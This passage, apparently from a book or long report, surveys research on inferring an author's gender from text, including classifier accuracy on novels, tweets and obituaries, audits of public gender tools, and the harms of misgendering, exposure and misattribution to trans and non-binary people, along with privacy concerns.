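Koolen and van Cranenburgh take the lower scores as a sign that gender differences are smaller among the nominees, but there are other possible explanations. The SVM was trained on popular fiction, and classifiers usually do worse on texts from a different source. Popular authors also tend to have several bestsellers, and Koolen and van Cranenburgh don't mention keeping each author's books together when they split the Riddle corpus. Having the same author in both the training and test sets could have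 raised the scores on popular fiction. The gap could also be due to chance. The SVM classified 36 of the 50 nominees correctly (72%), and a gap this large between the two collections would occur about one time in ten even if its true accuracy were the same on both.

The SVM was still well above chance on novels of the same kind, language and period, although it recognised only half of the women. It had therefore learned something that genre and translation don't explain, but it is hard to say what. The words with the most weight were mostly pronouns and other function words. Among less common words, "champagne", "lock" and "aunt" counted towards "female", and "crumble", "iron" (the verb) and "conversation" towards "male", which fits no obvious stereotype. A separate analysis of topics found a large difference in dialogue and colloquial language. If women's novels have more dialogue, that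 might account for some of their extra pronouns.

### Twitter users who contradict the averages

Averages for men and women can also hide groups that write in very different ways. Bamman and colleagues looked for such groups among 14,464 American Twitter users, who wrote 9.2 million tweets in the first half of 2011. They first built a logistic regression classifier that used the 10,000 most common words. It was 88.0% accurate, compared with 56% for always answering "male".

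On average, women used about 40% more emoticons and abbreviations such as "omg", and men mentioned about 30% more named people, products and organisations. But men also swore more, which is expressive, and many of the names they mentioned were of athletes and teams, which fans use to show their loyalties and connect with one another. The averages are therefore weak evidence for the familiar view that women are expressive and men informative.

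The researchers then used a program to sort the users into 20 clusters by the words they used, without considering gender. The program started with random groups, then repeatedly calculated each group's average word use and moved every user to the closest group until the groups settled. Of the 17 clusters with at least 100 users, 14 were at least 60% male or 60% female. Vocabulary was clearly related to gender, but in several different ways. Each figure in the last four columns is a percentage of all the words and symbols in the tweets.

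| Users | Women | Dictionary words | Slang such as "nah" | Emoticons and abbreviations | Taboo words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100% | 74.20 | 3.55 | 4.28 | 0.47 |
| All men | 0% | 74.90 | 3.35 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| Cluster with "hubs", "recipe" and "giveaway" | 89.6% | 75.58 | 1.93 | 3.27 | 0.14 |
| Cluster with "hipster" and "#oscars" | 63.0% | 77.09 | 1.82 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| Cluster with "finna" and "wyd" | 26.2% | 68.97 | 11.16 | 5.95 | 2.32 |
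| Cluster with "api" and "developer" | 14.6% | 77.72 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Cluster with "nhl" and "inning" | 10.6% | 75.92 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.36 |

Women used fewer dictionary words and more slang than men on average, but the cluster with the highest share of women did the opposite. Its members may have been older, since "hubs", a word they used, usually means "husband". The "finna" cluster was about three-quarters male, yet it used by far the most slang, and it used more emoticons and abbreviations than women did on average. Its vocabulary has features of African-American English, so comparing only men with women would have missed the role of race. Men in the software and sports clusters swore less than the average woman.

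Women in the sports cluster mentioned names about as often as the men in it, and much more often than men did on average. Bamman and colleagues conclude that men's more frequent use of names probably comes from hobbies and jobs that involve many names, rather than from a general preference for information. This agrees with Herring and Paolillo's result for blogs, and with Chen, Roth and Falenska's finding that RoBERTa often mislabelled women who wrote about games.

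No cluster was entirely male or female. In the clusters where one gender clearly dominated, 1,242 men were in mostly female clusters and 1,052 women in mostly male ones. To learn more about people who don't fit the averages, the researchers looked at whom each user talked to. They counted two users as connected if each had mentioned the other, at least two weeks apart. About 63% of these connections were between people of the same gender.

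Users whose language the classifier rated as typical of their gender had a larger share of same-gender contacts. Among the tenth of women whose language was most typical, 77% of contacts were women, compared with 40% among the tenth whose language was least typical. For men, the shares of male contacts were 78% and 49%. Users the classifier misclassified therefore tended to have a smaller share of same-gender contacts.

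One explanation is that people adapt their language to their audience, as Nguyen and colleagues suspected of the Dutch boy who wrote with heart symbols. Another is that shared interests affect both language and friendships. For example, a woman who follows ice hockey will use its vocabulary and may also meet more men. The correlation between language and contacts was moderate (0.38 for women and 0.33 for men), so much of the variation has other causes.

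Mislabelling could also explain some of the pattern. The researchers inferred gender from first names, so a woman with a mostly male name would appear in the data as a man who writes like a woman and talks mainly to women. Such names were rare in the sample, but if even 2% of the labels were wrong and the classifier identified all of those users' real genders, those cases would make up a sixth of its apparent mistakes.

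### From "air" to "air force"

A biography can reveal its subject's gender through facts about the person's life. In *Bias Aware AI* (2026), Saran and George of the University at Buffalo tested how well programs could still predict the subject's gender after words that signal it were replaced. They first changed titles such as "Mrs." to "Mx.", then pronouns to "they", and finally names to "This person" and gendered nouns to neutral ones, such as "actress" to "performer". The gender labels came from counting "he" and "she" in the original texts. Neither this test nor Dinan and colleagues' masking test on Wikipedia used the author's gender.

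The table gives accuracy after the first step and after all three. It also gives the accuracy of always answering "male", assuming the test texts have the same mix of male and female authors as the whole collection.

| Texts | Always "male" | Word counts | BERT | Llama 2, without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Wikipedia biographies | 83% | 91.1% → 86.5% | 92.3% → 88.2% | 95.2% → 82.8% |
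| Longer Wikipedia biographies | 70% | 94.7% → 92.7% | 93.2% → 87.7% | – |
| *New York Times* obituaries | 82% | 93.5% → 89.2% | 96.5% → 96.4% | 97.9% → 86.5% |

Llama 2 was 82.8% accurate on the short biographies, which is no better than calling everyone a man, because 83% of the subjects were men. Saran and George nevertheless describe this figure as well above chance, and stress that accuracy never fell below it. The strongest result is for the longer biographies, where a simple model based on word counts was still 92.7% accurate against a baseline of 70%.

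Some of that success came from names left in the text. The program for finding names missed many, especially non-Western ones and those with several parts. In a sample of Llama 2's explanations, 21% referred to a leftover name and another 28% relied on stereotypes about occupations, such as the assumption that a footballer in the Russian second division must be a man. These explanations are only suggestive, since the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer.

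The replacements also became clues. The word-count model treated "performer", which had replaced "actress" and "actor", as a sign of a woman. It did the same with "consort", a neutral replacement for "wife".

The word "air" had the sixth-highest weight towards "male" in the obituaries. Saran and George examined the ten words on either side of each use to find out why.

| Phrase | Men's obituaries | Women's obituaries |
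|---|---|---|
| "air force" | 782 | 11 |
| Other military phrases, such as "air corps" | 392 | 10 |
| Everyday phrases, such as "fresh air" and "on the air" | 156 | 95 |
| All uses of "air" | 1,847 | 214 |

Per obituary, military phrases were about 12 times as common for men as for women, while the everyday phrases were nearly three times as common for women. The total count of military phrases was 56 times as high for men, partly because there were about 4.6 times as many obituaries of men. The word predicts "male" because so many of the men had served in the air force. "World" also predicts "male", because of the phrase "world war".

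Deleting "air force" would make the subject's gender harder to guess, but it would also remove a fact about the person's career. The association reflects who served in the military and whose lives the newspaper chose to record. It isn't evidence of how men write, since a woman may have written any of the obituaries. A classifier that predicts authors' gender could still learn the same association if more of the men in its training set were veterans writing about their service. It might then label a woman "male" because she wrote a history of the air force.

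### How people guess an author's gender

Human readers use many of the same clues as the models and make some of the same mistakes. In the Dutch guessing game, Nguyen and colleagues found that most players guessed wrong for 32 of the 200 Twitter users, and the researchers' classifier misclassified about 62. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about ten users would appear in both. The actual overlap was 21, which suggests that these people wrote in ways that both the players and the classifier associated with the other sex.

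The players' guesses also varied widely between users. One 15-year-old girl wrote about her friends with hearts and drawn-out spellings, and 96% of players guessed that she was female. Only 46% guessed the same of a 40-year-old woman who joked about the fall of the Dutch government. Nguyen and colleagues cite this range to argue that researchers should treat gender in language as a continuum, because people differ in how much they emphasise their gender in their tweets.

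In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016), nine people judged the gender of each of 2,607 English-language Twitter users from a sample of 20 tweets. Individual guesses were right 75.7% of the time and majority votes 85.8%, compared with 82.9% for an SVM that had 100 tweets per user. Combining the votes with the SVM's predictions raised accuracy to 87.7%, so people and the SVM must have used partly different information.

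The readers' stereotypes were generally right about which words men and women use more, but the readers relied on them too much. For example, the use of words such as "players", "teams" and "athletes" had a correlation of 0.28 with the user being a man and 0.37 with readers thinking the user was a man. Readers also exaggerated the link between men and politics or technology, and between women and shopping, beauty or feelings. When the researchers trained a classifier on the readers' guesses instead of the users' own reports, it recognised about 79% of men, down from 85%, because it had learned from the readers to label more men as women.

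People see gender even in text that has no human author. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, had 1,060 Americans chat with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, and all of them knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the model how masculine or feminine to be, on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and participants rated each conversation on the same scale.

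The ratings followed the instructions but were less extreme than them. When the researchers asked for a style that was neither masculine nor feminine, the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint. At the masculine end of the scale, the models also seemed more masculine when discussing sport than when discussing relationships. One participant gave a model with "very feminine" instructions a rating on the masculine side because it showed knowledge of mixed martial arts, as the participant's husband or brother would. Another treated football as a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she had watched a game the day before.

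Readers can therefore agree about a writer's gender because they share the same expectations, even when there is no gender to detect. They also share expectations about descriptions of people. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 14,706 ratings of 316 phrases about appearance and found that 53% of the phrases were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. The 16 language models they tested only partly reproduced these associations.

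People differ in how much they rely on such associations. In a small trial reported in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), nine participants at a French university guessed people's gender from details such as occupation. Five relied on stereotypes, and four preferred neutral answers.

### Useful correlations and essential differences

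Koolen and van Cranenburgh use "essentialism" to mean treating a difference found in one dataset as an innate quality of all men or all women. They argue that gender classification encourages this in two ways. Researchers divide authors into two groups by gender before they begin, which makes gender the obvious explanation for whatever they find. The results also seem objective because a computer found the differences, even though a person chose the groups.

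Bamman and colleagues go further and call this kind of analysis "a house of mirrors" that can only confirm its starting assumption of two opposed genders. That seems too strong, because Herring and Paolillo also divided bloggers into men and women and found no overall difference in the words they studied. But a study that groups writers only by gender can't show that another division, such as age or profession, would describe them better, as the Twitter clusters did.

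The usual reply is that a correlation can be real and useful without being essential to gender. A marketing company that wants to know whether a blogger is a woman may not care whether the evidence comes from the blogger's style, hobbies or choice of genre. This reply has good support, since the Twitter classifier was 88% accurate and the stereotypes that Flekova and colleagues studied were mostly right about the direction of the difference. Bamman and colleagues concede that the approach may be adequate for someone who only wants to predict gender.

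The reply justifies using a classifier only on people like those in its training data, and only for as long as the correlations last. On the imaginary website with diaries and news blogs, counting "I" correctly identified the gender of 70% of bloggers. On a site with only diaries, the same classifier would label every blogger a woman and so misclassify all the men. Something similar may have happened in the Italian competition, where systems trained on other genres labelled almost every newspaper article "female".

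A feature can help a classifier predict an author's gender without explaining why men and women differ on it. If a classifier is accurate because the women's novels in a collection contain more pronouns, its accuracy is hardly evidence for the theory that women care more about relationships. Genre, audience, age or the amount of dialogue could produce the same score.

Even accurate descriptions of average differences can harm individuals. Koolen and van Cranenburgh cite psychologists who argue that descriptions of how men and women behave tend to become rules about how they should behave, and that people who don't conform meet disapproval. A woman who writes like the average man then seems abnormal, though she may write that way because she works as a software developer.

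They still want researchers to compare male and female authors, because publishers, critics and prize juries already treat the two differently. Women wrote only 26.2% of the novels nominated for the two Dutch prizes between 2007 and 2012. Juries may have overlooked good books by women, or preferred qualities they associated with men, or the books themselves may have differed. To find out which, researchers have to compare novels by men and women while controlling for genre, translation and readership.

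## Who is misclassified and what it costs them

A classifier can be nearly always right about one group of people and nearly always wrong about another. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2023) measured this for three online tools that anyone can use. uClassify's developers trained it on 11,000 blogs, half by men and half by women. Readable is a service for improving prose whose clients include Netflix and NASA. Gender Guesser, a free program from the website Hacker Factor, adds up fixed weights for certain words. Readable and Hacker Factor both advertise 70% accuracy but don't publish the evidence for it. uClassify gives no accuracy figure.

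### An audit of three public tools

The researchers collected 660,000 Reddit comments and 2.05 million posts from 2,588 Tumblr blogs, written by men, women and non-binary people. They labelled each Tumblr blogger by the gender or pronouns in their profile. Just over a fifth of the Reddit comments came from people who had stated their gender. The researchers labelled the rest by forum, so anyone commenting in a forum for women counted as a woman.

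The table shows the share of men's and women's texts that each tool labelled correctly. The averages weight both genders equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Tool | Reddit: men | Reddit: women | Reddit: average | Tumblr: men | Tumblr: women | Tumblr: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uClassify | 13.4% | 95.1% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 88.8% | 52.2% |
| Readable | 41.0% | 54.7% | 47.8% | 36.9% | 46.2% | 41.6% |
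| Gender Guesser | 55.2% | 58.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 54.4% | 48.6% |

None of the tools came close to 70% accuracy. uClassify labeled about 87% of men's Reddit comments "female". Readable's scores are low partly because it can also return "neutral", which counted as a mistake. When it returned a gender on Reddit, it was right about 57% of the time.

The test was hard because the tools had to classify one comment at a time, and some of the Reddit labels are probably wrong. The tools might do better on longer texts, but their websites also accept short ones, and a user who pastes in a single comment gets an answer little better than chance.

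For non-binary authors, "male" and "female" are both wrong. uClassify labelled more than 91% of their texts "female". Readable also used "female" most often, for more than 47% of their texts, but it labelled about 18% of their Reddit comments and 16.5% of their Tumblr posts "neutral". Gender Guesser labelled about 51% of their Reddit comments "male" and about 54% of their Tumblr posts "female", although one passage of the article swaps these two labels.

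The tools misgender non-binary people because they have no correct label for them. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the tools repeat a stereotype of non-binary people as effeminate, but their audit is weak evidence that the tools treat non-binary writing as especially feminine. uClassify labels almost everyone "female", so it would label non-binary people that way even if their writing had nothing feminine about it. On Tumblr, Gender Guesser labelled about 54% of women's posts "female", the same share as for non-binary people, and at least as large a share of men's.

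### Adding a third label

As a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify writers as "male", "female" or "non-binary". They used 660,000 texts from each site, with 240,000 by men, 240,000 by women and 180,000 by non-binary people. Always answering "male" would therefore be right 36% of the time.

| Training texts | Test texts | All authors | Non-binary authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 84.4% | 93% |
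| Tumblr | Tumblr | 67.1% | 66% |
| Reddit | Tumblr | 37% | 32.8% |
| Tumblr | Reddit | 38% | 75% |
| Tumblr, then 15,000 from Reddit | Reddit | 77% | 90% |
| Reddit, then 15,000 from Tumblr | Tumblr | 52% | 61.7% |

BERT did far better than the public tools on the site it was trained on, but on the other site it barely beat a program that always outputs "male". Training on data from both sites gave 79% on Reddit and 67% on Tumblr. Jaiswal and colleagues regard the fifth row as the most realistic, because a platform could start from someone else's model and add a small number of its own examples. They call this few-shot learning, but it took 5,000 labelled comments for each gender. Few platforms could collect that many from non-binary users who had volunteered their gender.

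The 93% for non-binary authors on Reddit may reflect the forums' subject more than how non-binary people write. The researchers assume that only non-binary people comment in forums for non-binary people, so some labels are probably wrong, as with other labels taken from forums. In one of the article's examples, the commenter explains that people may use both "he" and "they" as pronouns. BERT could identify that comment by its subject, but might have no evidence to use when the same person writes about cooking.

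An experiment with ChatGPT supports this explanation. The researchers asked it to label 1,500 texts each from Reddit and Tumblr, without training it on either site. It correctly labelled 87.8% of non-binary authors' comments on Reddit but only 48.2% of non-binary bloggers' posts on Tumblr, where people write about anything they like. Its overall accuracy was 75.7% on Reddit and 39.7% on Tumblr.

The Tumblr labels are more reliable because they come from the bloggers themselves, but the researchers divided the posts at random rather than keeping each blogger's posts together. With about 800 posts per blog, practically every blogger in the test set was also in the training set, so BERT may have learned to recognise individual bloggers. A fairer test would use non-binary people who were not in the training set, writing in forums unrelated to gender.

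Suppose the third label did work as well as the fifth row suggests. It would spare many non-binary people a wrong label, but it would also let someone search for them. Imagine a site where 3% of users are non-binary, and a classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly gives the same label to 5% of everyone else. For every 1,000 users, it would label as non-binary

30 × 0.90 + 970 × 0.05 = 27 + 48.5 = 75.5

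people, and only 36% of those labels would be right. The 3% and the 5% are invented, but the result is typical of a search for a small group. Most people on the list would not be non-binary, yet the list would contain nine-tenths of the non-binary users in about a thirteenth of the names. Someone who wanted to harass them could check the rest by hand.

### Misgendering

There is direct evidence that platforms misgender users, although it concerns systems that use more than text. In an article for Inverse, a non-binary writer described finding in Twitter's account settings that the platform had inferred the writer's gender as "female". The writer could change the label, but only after discovering that it existed.

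Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, asked 109 Twitter users to look up the gender label on their own accounts. It was wrong for 21, or 19%. Six of 24 gay men had the wrong label, compared with two of 25 straight men. The researchers took this as confirmation that Twitter feminised gay men, but with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in nine. They also recruited people through Twitter, and 61% of the respondents did not know whether they had told the company their gender, so some of the correct labels weren't inferences.

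Their larger survey, *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025), is better evidence. It recruited about 1,500 users of the same platform, now called X, through a paid survey site. Roughly half said they had not given X their gender, and the researchers analysed only this group's labels.

| Users who had not given X their gender | Wrong label |
|---|---|
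| Men | 7% |
| Women | 13% |
| Straight | 5% |
| Not straight | 18% |
| Cisgender | 6% |
| Not cisgender | 40% |

Cisgender people are those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth, but the researchers sorted people into the last two rows largely by how they expressed their gender. Gender expression was by far the strongest predictor of a wrong label. Sex and sexual orientation no longer had a statistically significant effect when the researchers analysed them together with gender expression. X says it infers gender from a user's "profile and activity", which could include names, photographs and accounts followed, so the survey can't show how much of the error comes from what people write.

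Among survey respondents with an opinion, 74% disagreed that the platform should assume a user's gender, and those with a wrong label were more hostile to the practice than others. One user whom X had labelled male wondered if the reason was their posts about research and politics, and found the idea sexist. The survey measured opinions of the practice, not distress or its consequences. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that misgendering causes "tangible and measurable harm", but the comments they quote as evidence are mostly from people imagining how someone else would feel.

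Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), asked 13 transgender people in long telephone interviews about software that recognises gender from faces, bodies or voices. Seven thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than by a person, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said that they could correct a person, or that a computer's judgement would seem more objective. One compared repeated misgendering to "death by a thousand paper cuts". Those who expected to mind less said they would blame a badly designed machine.

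These were mainly reactions from a small group to imagined situations. Hamidi and colleagues also cite an American survey in which 41% of transgender respondents had attempted suicide, rising to 56% among those whose coworkers regularly misgendered them. These figures are a serious reason for caution, but they concern misgendering by people rather than software, and workplaces where misgendering is common may be hostile in other ways.

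Adding more gender categories may not solve the problem. Several people interviewed by Hamidi and colleagues objected that gender is internal, so no list of labels would let a machine read it from the outside. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) found the opposite assumption throughout research on recognising gender from faces. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the 58 papers Keyes examined treated gender as binary, and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Among the papers specifically about gender, over 80% treated it as purely physical.

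Text classifiers don't need the physical assumption, but they usually share the other two. Most training sets give each author one of two labels and apply it to everything that person wrote. If a trans woman blogged before and after her transition, a dataset with one label per author can't record how she described herself in each period. The transgender novelist among Koolen and van Cranenburgh's prize nominees posed the same problem.

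### Advertising, prices and jobs

A platform that infers gender can let a company show an advertisement only to men, and X infers gender partly for this purpose. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that advertisers can tolerate many wrong labels, since a campaign may still be profitable if a fifth of the people who see it are not the gender it targets. A platform therefore has little commercial reason to correct the mistakes. Their surveys did not cover which advertisements people saw, so the claim that misclassified users miss job offers or pay higher prices remains a prediction.

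VentureBeat reported that some ticket machines in Berlin used facial recognition to give women a discount for International Women's Day. A woman misclassified as a man would have missed the discount. Keyes worried about what such systems would do to trans people. A shop could similarly infer gender from a customer's messages and use it to set prices, although the Berlin machines are not evidence that any shop does.

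According to Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, Amazon's abandoned recruitment program learned from the company's past hiring, which had favoured men. It gave a lower score to an applicant who had been president of a "women's chess club", but treated membership of a chess club as a good sign. The program penalised wording associated with being a woman without having to label anyone "female", so this wasn't author gender inference in the strict sense. A company can therefore remove the gender field from its records, never run a gender classifier, and still treat women's applications differently because of how they are written.

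Chatbots that adjust their advice to an inferred gender could have a similar effect, with less chance that the user would notice.

### Exposure

A correct inference can be more dangerous than a wrong one for people whose safety or employment depends on others not knowing that they are trans, non-binary or gay. The trans people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed feared losing jobs, being attacked, or being screened by a machine before entering a public toilet. One worried that software would flag trans people as frauds because their apparent gender didn't match their profile.

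*Predictive Insights into LGBTQ+ Minority Stress* (2024) raises the same concern about related models, which look for signs of stress in Reddit posts by LGBTQ+ people. It warns that someone could copy its methods to identify and "out" a user, though it describes this as unlikely. The researchers kept their data private.

Two reports from 2026 show that some authorities want this kind of information. TransVitae's *Pentagon Is Searching Medical Records to Find Trans Troops* (2026) says the American military was reportedly searching medical records to identify transgender members for separation from the service. TransVitae's *Kansas Points to Social Media in Defense of Anti-Trans Law* (2026) says Kansas cited trans and intersex plaintiffs' social media posts in court while defending restrictions on identity documents and toilets. The Kansas officials already knew who the plaintiffs were, and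 medical records are a far better source than writing style. Neither report mentions a text classifier. Exposure by author gender inference is therefore still a predicted harm, but language models have made the technique easy to use for authorities that want the information.

### Wrong leads in investigations

Jaiswal and colleagues cite a proposal to infer gender from posts to reduce the number of suspects in cybercrime cases. Suppose ten men and ten women are equally likely to have written a threat, and a classifier that is right 76% of the time labels the author male. The probability that any particular man wrote it rises from 5% to 7.6%, and for each woman it falls to 2.4%, so the label is weak evidence against anyone. An investigator who crossed all the women off the list would have a 24% chance of crossing off the author.

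Gender can also affect investigations that don't try to infer it, such as those that use authorship attribution to pick the most likely author from a list of suspects. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested whether mistakes in such attributions depend on gender, age or native language. For the gender test, they found 2,842 men, 2,991 women and 1,149 trans people on Reddit who had identified themselves as such in their "flair", a tag beside the username. They trained the attribution program on about 5,000 words by each author and tested it on ten of that author's newer comments, with four, eight or 16 suspects at a time.

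When the true author was among the suspects, the program seemed fair. With 16 suspects, it named the right author about 70% of the time, whatever the mix of men, women and trans people. Men's and women's comments were also about equally likely to be attributed to the wrong person.

Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the list of suspects, so every answer was wrong. The program assigned both women's and men's comments more often to others of the same gender. This pattern was clear with four or eight suspects but weaker with 16, where it met only the looser of their two tests of statistical significance. They found a similar tendency for people of the same generation and for non-native speakers of English, especially those who shared a first language. The tests without the true author covered only men and women, so it is unknown whether a trans author's text would tend to be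 assigned to other trans people.

The second set-up is closer to many real investigations, because the police or an employer can't be sure that the author is on their list. If a woman who isn't a suspect wrote an anonymous complaint, the female suspects face a higher risk of false accusation than the male ones. Checking the result with a gender classifier could make this worse. The classifier would probably label the complaint "female", which would look like independent support for accusing one of the women. But both programs would be using the same features of the text, so the second result would add much less evidence than it seemed to.

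Some people run a higher risk of misattribution whatever their gender. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) used five models to rank large groups of authors by their similarity to texts of known authorship, and counted how often each person appeared in the top ten for texts by someone else. Under one model, the most affected of 111,396 Reddit users appeared 39 times as often as expected. People whose writing was close to the average for the whole group faced the highest risk, since they resembled more of the other authors. The study did not use demographic information, so it doesn't show which demographic groups these people belonged to.

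Both studies measure errors in experiments. Neither documents an innocent person who got into trouble this way, but both show which innocent people such a system would be more likely to accuse.

### Would better accuracy help?

Better accuracy would reduce some of these harms. Fewer men and women would find the wrong gender in their settings, fewer women would miss a discount meant for them, and a guess about a suspect's gender would mislead investigators less often. A classifier with two labels would still misclassify every non-binary person, however accurate it was for everyone else.

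Alipoormolabashi and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately a model identified authors and how fairly it spread its mistakes. The least accurate of their five models was the fairest, while the most accurate ranked 4,290 Reddit users among its top ten candidate authors more than twice as often as expected.

Deliberate discrimination becomes more effective as accuracy improves. If an employer hides a job advertisement from everyone labelled "female", 20% of women can still see it when the classifier correctly labels 80% of them, but only 5% can when it correctly labels 95%.

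Exposure gets worse for the same reason. Suppose an agency holds official records for 1,000 people, including ten trans men and women whose records still show the sex assigned to them at birth. It runs a classifier on everyone's posts and investigates anyone whose inferred gender doesn't match their record.

| Classifier's accuracy | Trans people flagged | Other people flagged | Flagged people who are trans |
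|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |

At 80% accuracy, the list would be almost useless to the agency but would still put 198 other people under suspicion for no reason. At 99%, half the people on the list would be trans. The calculation assumes that the classifier is as accurate for trans people as for everyone else, which the X survey makes doubtful. Making it equally accurate would make it fairer by the usual measures, and would also put more trans people on the list.

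Some objections don't depend on accuracy. Many of the X users who commented on gender inference saw it as an invasion of privacy, and a person who has chosen not to state a gender may resent a correct guess as much as a wrong one.

### The case for inferring gender

The best argument for inferring gender is that discrimination is hard to find without it. To discover that a recruitment program gives women lower scores, someone has to know which applicants are women. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, who mostly criticize the practice, accept that inference can fill gaps in records. Dong and Wang also defend imputation only for this use.

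Even in this role, wrong labels distort the result. Suppose a magazine accepts 40% of men's submissions and 30% of women's, receives equal numbers from each, and did not ask for anyone's gender. A researcher labels the authors with a classifier that is right about 80% of the men and 80% of the women. The acceptance rates for the two labelled groups would then be

"male": 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%

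"female": 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%

and a ten-point gap would look like six. The researcher could divide by 0.6 to recover the true gap, much as one can correct an estimate of the share of women in a group. This works only if the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the editors' decisions. If the editors dislike a style that the classifier treats as feminine, men who write that way will be both mislabelled and rejected, and the study will blame the editors for a bias against women that may partly be a bias against a style. Non-binary writers would disappear from the comparison altogether.

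Moderation provides another argument, this one for inferring something about individuals. LGBTQ+ people sometimes use slurs about themselves in a friendly or defiant way, and automatic filters may remove their posts as abuse. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports that language models classified such posts poorly even when the prompt stated that the author belonged to the group. Two of the models reached their best F1 scores on these posts when the prompt also included explanatory examples, but those scores were only 0.47 and 0.53.

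*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that tries to supply the missing context. Its developers used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label whether each user's tweet and self-description signalled an LGBTQ+ affiliation, then trained the part of the system that represents the user on these labels. They treat the label as a clue to the meaning of the post, not as a fact about the person, and they acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent. But a platform that stored such labels to protect its LGBTQ+ users would also have a list of the users it had labelled as LGBTQ+.

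People who defend or tolerate gender inference attach conditions. Lockhart and colleagues' advice on names, such as preferring totals to individual labels, would also suit text. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues would have platforms ask users for their gender and, if users decline to answer, infer it only with their consent. Requiring consent would rule out most advertising uses and some studies of discrimination, because a historian can't ask dead novelists for consent. A company that wants to check its own hiring, however, can ask its applicants.

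## Privacy and the law on inferred gender

A woman who reviews boots under a username may not have told anyone her gender. If the shop infers it from her wording and stores the result, it has information about her that she never gave it. European law and some American state laws give her rights over that information, and in Europe those rights can apply even when the guess is wrong.

### Consent and context

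People who publish a text, such as a review, accept that others will learn what it states. On one view, they don't agree to every inference that software can draw from it, because they can hardly accept conclusions they couldn't have foreseen. Wang and Feamster's survey suggests that most people are bad at foreseeing such conclusions.

Another version of the argument draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. Customers write reviews to help other customers choose boots. A shop that uses those reviews to build profiles for advertisers sends information about the writers to new people for a new purpose, even though the reviews were already public.

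Someone can infer a person's trait without any secret leaking, so *Position* separates inference from the better-known risk that a language model will repeat private text from its training data. The inferred trait may belong to a bystander who has never used the model.

A wrong guess about a writer's gender can affect her privacy even though it reveals no fact about her. For example, a shop might store the guess under her name, treat her as that gender and share the guess with others. She can't correct it if she doesn't know about it.

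A company's guesses about authors' gender raise more concern than a reader's, mainly because the company records them, combines them with other data and acts on them, whereas most readers forget theirs. Readers have always guessed. In 1858, Charles Dickens wrote to George Eliot that her first book of fiction seemed to him to be by a woman. He was right, and few people would say he had wronged her by noticing. Software can make such guesses about millions of people for a few cents each, but scale alone doesn't explain the concern, because making more guesses would not turn harmless ones into harmful ones.

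Many people don't keep their gender private, which also supports the objection. Someone who signs reviews "Margaret" loses little privacy when a program labels her "female". A trans person who has told only a few friends loses more, as does a woman who has chosen a neutral username to avoid harassment. The objection is therefore a good reason not to forbid guessing, but a weaker reason to oppose rules on storing and using the guesses.

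### What ChatGPT users found acceptable

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The researchers' program extracted facts from each person's messages, then used a language model to draw conclusions that went beyond those facts. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user felt pressure to work while ill.

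Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the program added six that it rated as especially sensitive. One participant had only 11 inferences, so the study collected 215 sets of ratings on five-point scales.

Average comfort with the inferences was 3.97 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74 for comfort, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. This fits the argument that people don't consent to conclusions they can't foresee.

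Mistakes bothered people more often than correct guesses. Participants rated 166 inferences accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of them, or 9%. They rated about 34 inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22, or roughly two-thirds. The program made some of these mistakes because it treated everything in a chat as information about the user, including a pasted job description and messages from someone else who shared the account. One of the accurate but unwelcome inferences concerned legal records related to a participant's gender identity, which the participant called a sensitive topic "in the current political climate".

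Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and why.

| Use of the inference | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| The chatbot company improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose which ads to show | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

Participants said they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company but not with the others. That choice may have given them less control than they thought, because *Position* reports that in 2025, rating a ChatGPT answer with a thumbs up or down let OpenAI train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training.

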